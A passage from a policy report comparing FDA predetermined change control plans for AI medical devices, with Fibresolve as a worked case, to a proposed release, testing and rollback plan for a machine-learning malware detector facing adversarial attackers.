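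Continuous learning would catch only about 40 more files than weekly releases, and an attacker who taught the detector to overlook another 40 would cancel that benefit. The figure also overstates the benefit, because a detector that learns from labelled files can't learn from malware it missed until someone labels it correctly. But real losses are less steady than the comparison assumes, and a new criminal campaign may do most of its damage within days, before a weekly release can respond.

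### Frequent frozen releases

For most malware detectors, it is therefore better to freeze each version but release new ones often. EASA's guidance already recommends some of the necessary tools: automated building and testing, checks for drift in recorded data, and strict version control so that only tested and approved models go into use. A detector's maker could run the same automated tests on every weekly version and add new attacks from human experts every few months.

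Urgent threats need a faster response than a regular model release. EASA separates the learned model from the ordinary software around it, and a malware detector can use the same division. The company can add a signature that blocks a newly disguised file the same day, without changing the model. If criminals reuse the disguise on other files, the company may have to release a new model early, after testing it at least for false alarms and known attacks.

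Freezing is less suitable for network monitors that learn what is normal for each customer. A bank that opens a new data centre may see false alarms for days if its monitor can't adjust. The vendor could collect the bank's new traffic, train a new model separately and test it with simulated attacks before replacing the old one. But with 5,000 customers and weekly updates, the vendor would have to verify 5,000 models a week, which only automated tests could manage.

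An outside authority could not repeat the full W-shaped process for every weekly version, but it could approve the release procedure once. The Cyber Resilience Act's full quality assurance works this way, and regulators similarly approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The auditor would need access to the rejected versions as well as the released ones. If the company had rejected no versions in a year of weekly releases, the auditor should check whether the tests were too easy.

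## Medical devices whose future changes are approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device that uses AI. The manufacturer may then release any update that the plan describes and that passes the plan's tests, without a new application. EASA, by contrast, approves only one frozen model. A malware detector needs something like a change control plan, but its plan would also have to work against people who want the detector to fail.

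### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA described such plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the law on medical devices. Under that section, a change consistent with an approved plan doesn't need a new application. The FDA can require the plan to set performance requirements and provide for notification if the device stops working as intended.

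The FDA then published a draft of the detailed guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of the current text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three-part plan. The guidance isn't binding, but if a maker departs from its authorised plan, the device will generally be considered adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

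Other regulators are moving the same way. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for these plans in 2023. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the EU may add them to its law on medical devices. (The AI Act already exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance.)

### The three parts of a plan

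The description of modifications lists the maker's planned changes to the device. The FDA wants a small number of specific, testable changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another brand of scanner. The maker must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes can't give the device a new intended use.

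The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and check each change. It has four components:

1. **Data.** The maker sets out how it will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from its developers. The guidance also asks what would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data.
2. **Retraining.** The protocol identifies the parts of the model that may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
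3. **Performance tests.** The maker chooses the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria beforehand. If a new version fails and the cause lies in the change itself, the maker must record the failure and not release the version.
4. **Updates.** The maker explains how it will install the new version, inform users and monitor the results. The guidance asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version, but only "if applicable".

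The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and their cumulative effect.

One hypothetical example in the guidance is an alarm for intensive-care patients. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the medical term for recall, doesn't fall more than a fixed margin below the original model's. The maker can put a retrained version straight into use if it meets both conditions. But if the new model can also predict emergencies, the maker can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan contains no tests for predictions.

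### Fibresolve, before and after an update

Fibresolve is a program that examines lung scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors use its answer alongside other evidence. The FDA (2025) cleared a version with a change control plan in November 2025 and published a summary of the plan. The plan permits a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs alongside the scan. After any of these changes, the new version must be at least "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance.

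The maker, Imvaria, has since used the plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compare the original model with version 2, which adds a second neural network that also considers age, sex and lung capacity. If any of this information is missing, the system falls back on version 1. (The paper, which has several authors from Imvaria, dates the plan to the device's original authorisation in 2024, but the FDA's summary presents it as a later addition.)

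Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 identified 34 of the 83, a sensitivity of 41.0%, and version 2 identified 37, or 44.6%. Among the other 217 patients, false positives fell from 29 to 26. To pass, version 2 had to show that its sensitivity was not lower by more than ten percentage points. It passed comfortably, since the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1.

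It is much less certain that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the improvement as modest and not statistically significant. The ten-point margin is also generous for this device, because a drop of that size from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients that version 1 finds.

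A change control plan can preserve the quality of the original evidence but doesn't improve it, so the update also inherited weaknesses from the original study. The FDA's first review, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, noted that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment. It also disagreed with the study's main criteria. The study compared the device's sensitivity with that of a cautious expert panel and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly leaves unflagged) with a fixed 80%, which favoured the device on both measures. The FDA still found a "small probable benefit" and required a further study with modern scans after release. Version 2 then qualified on the same 300 old cases.

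### How makers use the plans

The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, but most of the growth since 2018 came before the guidance on plans for future changes was final. The FDA database marks Fibresolve as having an authorised plan. Researchers can use this field to count plans, but it doesn't show whether a plan permits continuous learning or how many updates the maker has released under it. A maker that follows its plan records each change in its own quality system instead of filing an application.

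The guidance covers both continuous learning and periodic retraining. For automatic updates, the agency asks makers to consider limits on how far the model can change and to consult it early, because this is "an evolving area". Fibresolve's update was much more conservative. Its developers built a second model, tested it and kept the first as a fallback. The update is evidence that the approval system can handle an occasional new version, but it doesn't show whether the system can handle a device that changes every night.

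### Can a series of good updates make a device worse?

Because small losses can add up over many updates, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. For architecture changes, Fibresolve's published summary mentions only "the prior version" and the statistical standards of the original study. Those standards require a sensitivity above 30%, so sensitivity could slowly decline from 41% unless the full plan also requires a comparison with the original version.

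Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the statute also requires the new device to be compared with the version the FDA reviewed before those changes. This prevents a decline in the older device from lowering the standard for new ones, at least until the FDA clears the changed version separately.

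Makers can also overfit to the test by submitting whichever model scores best on it. Suppose a company trains 20 candidate models that all detect exactly 90% of cases, with independent errors. On a test of 1,000 positive cases, the best of them will score about 91.8% by luck. If the company submits that model, the apparent improvement isn't real, and the company may do the same thing next month. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes an acceptance gate to block such false improvements.

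Under the guidance, makers should keep developers away from the test data and explain what protects a test set that they use repeatedly. Imvaria trained version 2 on patients outside the test set, which prevents the most direct form of cheating. But each further version it tests on the same 300 cases will make the result harder to trust. The problem gets worse when an AI model grades the candidates, since developers can train a model to score well with that particular grader. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for AI graders, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected by an AI grader.

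A third objection is that performance can vary between hospitals, especially if each hospital's copy adapts to its own patients. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) argues that the ethical debate has concentrated instead on whether to allow updates at all. The FDA recommends test data from several sites that didn't supply the training data, and a description of the local conditions that justify a local change. These are good rules, but following them takes a lot of data. The Fibresolve study used cases from two centres, and only 40 patients with the disease had scans of the recommended quality. Twenty such patients per hospital would be too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 55% from one of 40%.

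### Monitoring after approval

The FDA expects makers to track safety and performance as they update a device, but its guidance frames much of this as questions, such as whether the maker has a plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why it doesn't need one. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises the guidance for not saying how to measure safety over time. The paper suggests ongoing limits on measures such as cumulative regret, the total harm from decisions that turned out worse than the best available alternative.

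Fibresolve doesn't yet provide much evidence that monitoring works. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention continuous checks for drift but report results only from the old cases. The post-release study that the FDA required should be more informative because it uses modern scans.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices based on generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, the FDA's discussion paper suggests that makers could repeat benchmark tests on modified devices. That would help with changes the maker knows about, but a hospital's scanners or patient population can also change while the model stays the same.

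### A change control plan for the malware detector

The same three parts would work for the malware detector. The numbers in this plan are illustrative, and a real company would have to justify its own based on the harm that missed malware and false alarms can cause.

Without a new approval, the company may retrain the model every week on newly labelled files, adjust the score threshold, and remove features that attackers have learned to manipulate. It needs a new approval to extend the detector to other file types, let it learn on customers' computers, or have it delete files that it now only quarantines. The company also needs approval to add a preference for certain legitimate programs, because Skylight used such a preference to get past Cylance.

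No uploader may supply more than 0.1% of the training files. Test files never enter the training set, and every ordinary malicious file in the test must be newer than the training data.

**Tests.** Each new version must pass all of these before release:

| Test | Requirement | Files tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, unaltered malware | Detects at least 95% | 3,000 | At least 2,871 detected |
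| Harmless files | False alarms on at most 0.01% | 1,000,000 | At most 83 false alarms |
| Fixed attack suite with ten kinds of alteration | Detects at least 80% of each kind | 400 of each kind | At least 334 of each kind detected |

Because a model can pass a test by luck, the pass marks are stricter than the requirements. A model that only just meets a requirement has less than a 5% chance of passing the test for it. To pass all ten parts of the attack suite reliably, the detector would need to catch about 88% of each kind of altered file. The company also holds back any version whose overall score on the suite is more than two points below the first approved version's.

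**Rollback.** The company releases a new version to 1% of customers for the first six hours. If more than 0.05% of their harmless files set off alarms, the company restores the previous version within an hour. After the full release, it does the same if the detector catches fewer than 90% of 400 confirmed malicious files from customers' networks. The company keeps the last four versions that passed.

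**Impact assessment.** The company tests the changes both separately and together. For instance, lowering a threshold might compensate for removing a feature but also add false alarms.

Suppose that in week 20 the retrained model catches 2,910 of the 3,000 new malicious files and raises 61 false alarms. Both results are good, but the model catches only 318 of the 400 malicious files padded with harmless text, so the company can't release it. Customers keep the previous week's model, which may miss more ordinary malware, while the developers look for the cause. Under EN 304 223, the company could have released the retrained model anyway.

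### Where the medical analogy breaks

Conditions also change in medicine. Doctors revised the guidelines for diagnosing pulmonary fibrosis after the Fibresolve study, and hospitals buy new scanners. But patients don't try to fool the software, and this difference affects nearly every part of the plan.

Comparison with the original version is a much weaker test for malware, because the original catches less new malware as it ages. At the rate of decline assumed in the comparison of release schedules, a detector that caught 95% of new malware at release would catch 71% a year later. A new version that caught 75% would then be better than the original but still a poor product. The plan therefore sets a fixed minimum detection rate for new malware and compares versions with the original only on the attack suite.

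Detection rates also mean less when someone can try again. A patient usually has one scan, and another patient's result doesn't help the disease escape notice. An attacker can send ten differently altered files. If the detector catches each with an independent probability of 80%, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Requiring 95% would lower this to about 40%, which is still high for a bank. The plan should therefore limit an attacker's attempts where possible, for example by isolating a computer after several blocked files.

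Publishing the plan could also help attackers. The FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, which helps doctors decide how far to rely on a device. If the summary listed the ten alterations used in the tests, attackers could choose one that isn't on the list. The company could instead publish its results and its assumptions about the attacker, and keep the exact alterations secret. Its developers would still learn the fixed suite over time, so an outside laboratory should add a secret attack every three months.

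Attackers can also work within the approved limits. The FDA's question about malicious data is a sensible precaution for a hospital archive, but a malware-detection company routinely receives files from criminals. The limit on each uploader does little against someone with a thousand accounts, and gradual poisoning aimed at one program might leave all the scores in the table above their pass marks.

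Even the rollback rule can help an attacker. Criminals who know how to evade last week's version could try to poison this week's training data so that the new model blocks a popular harmless program. The false alarms would make the company restore the version the criminals can evade. Imvaria can safely keep version 1 as a fallback because that model doesn't become easier to fool as more people study it. The detector's company should test the previous version against the latest attacks before restoring it. If that version fails, the company can keep the new one and exempt the wrongly blocked files by their hashes, which won't match copies that criminals have altered.

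Rollback doesn't help if a new evasion technique gets past both versions. Signatures can block the known files, but a lasting fix may need a feature or model design that the plan doesn't cover. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* similarly objects that plans for medical devices cover only the changes a maker can anticipate when it applies. A hospital can often keep using the old model while the regulator reviews such a change, but a bank under attack can't wait months. A plan for a malware detector therefore also needs an emergency route, with a short list of tests before release and a full outside review within a few weeks.
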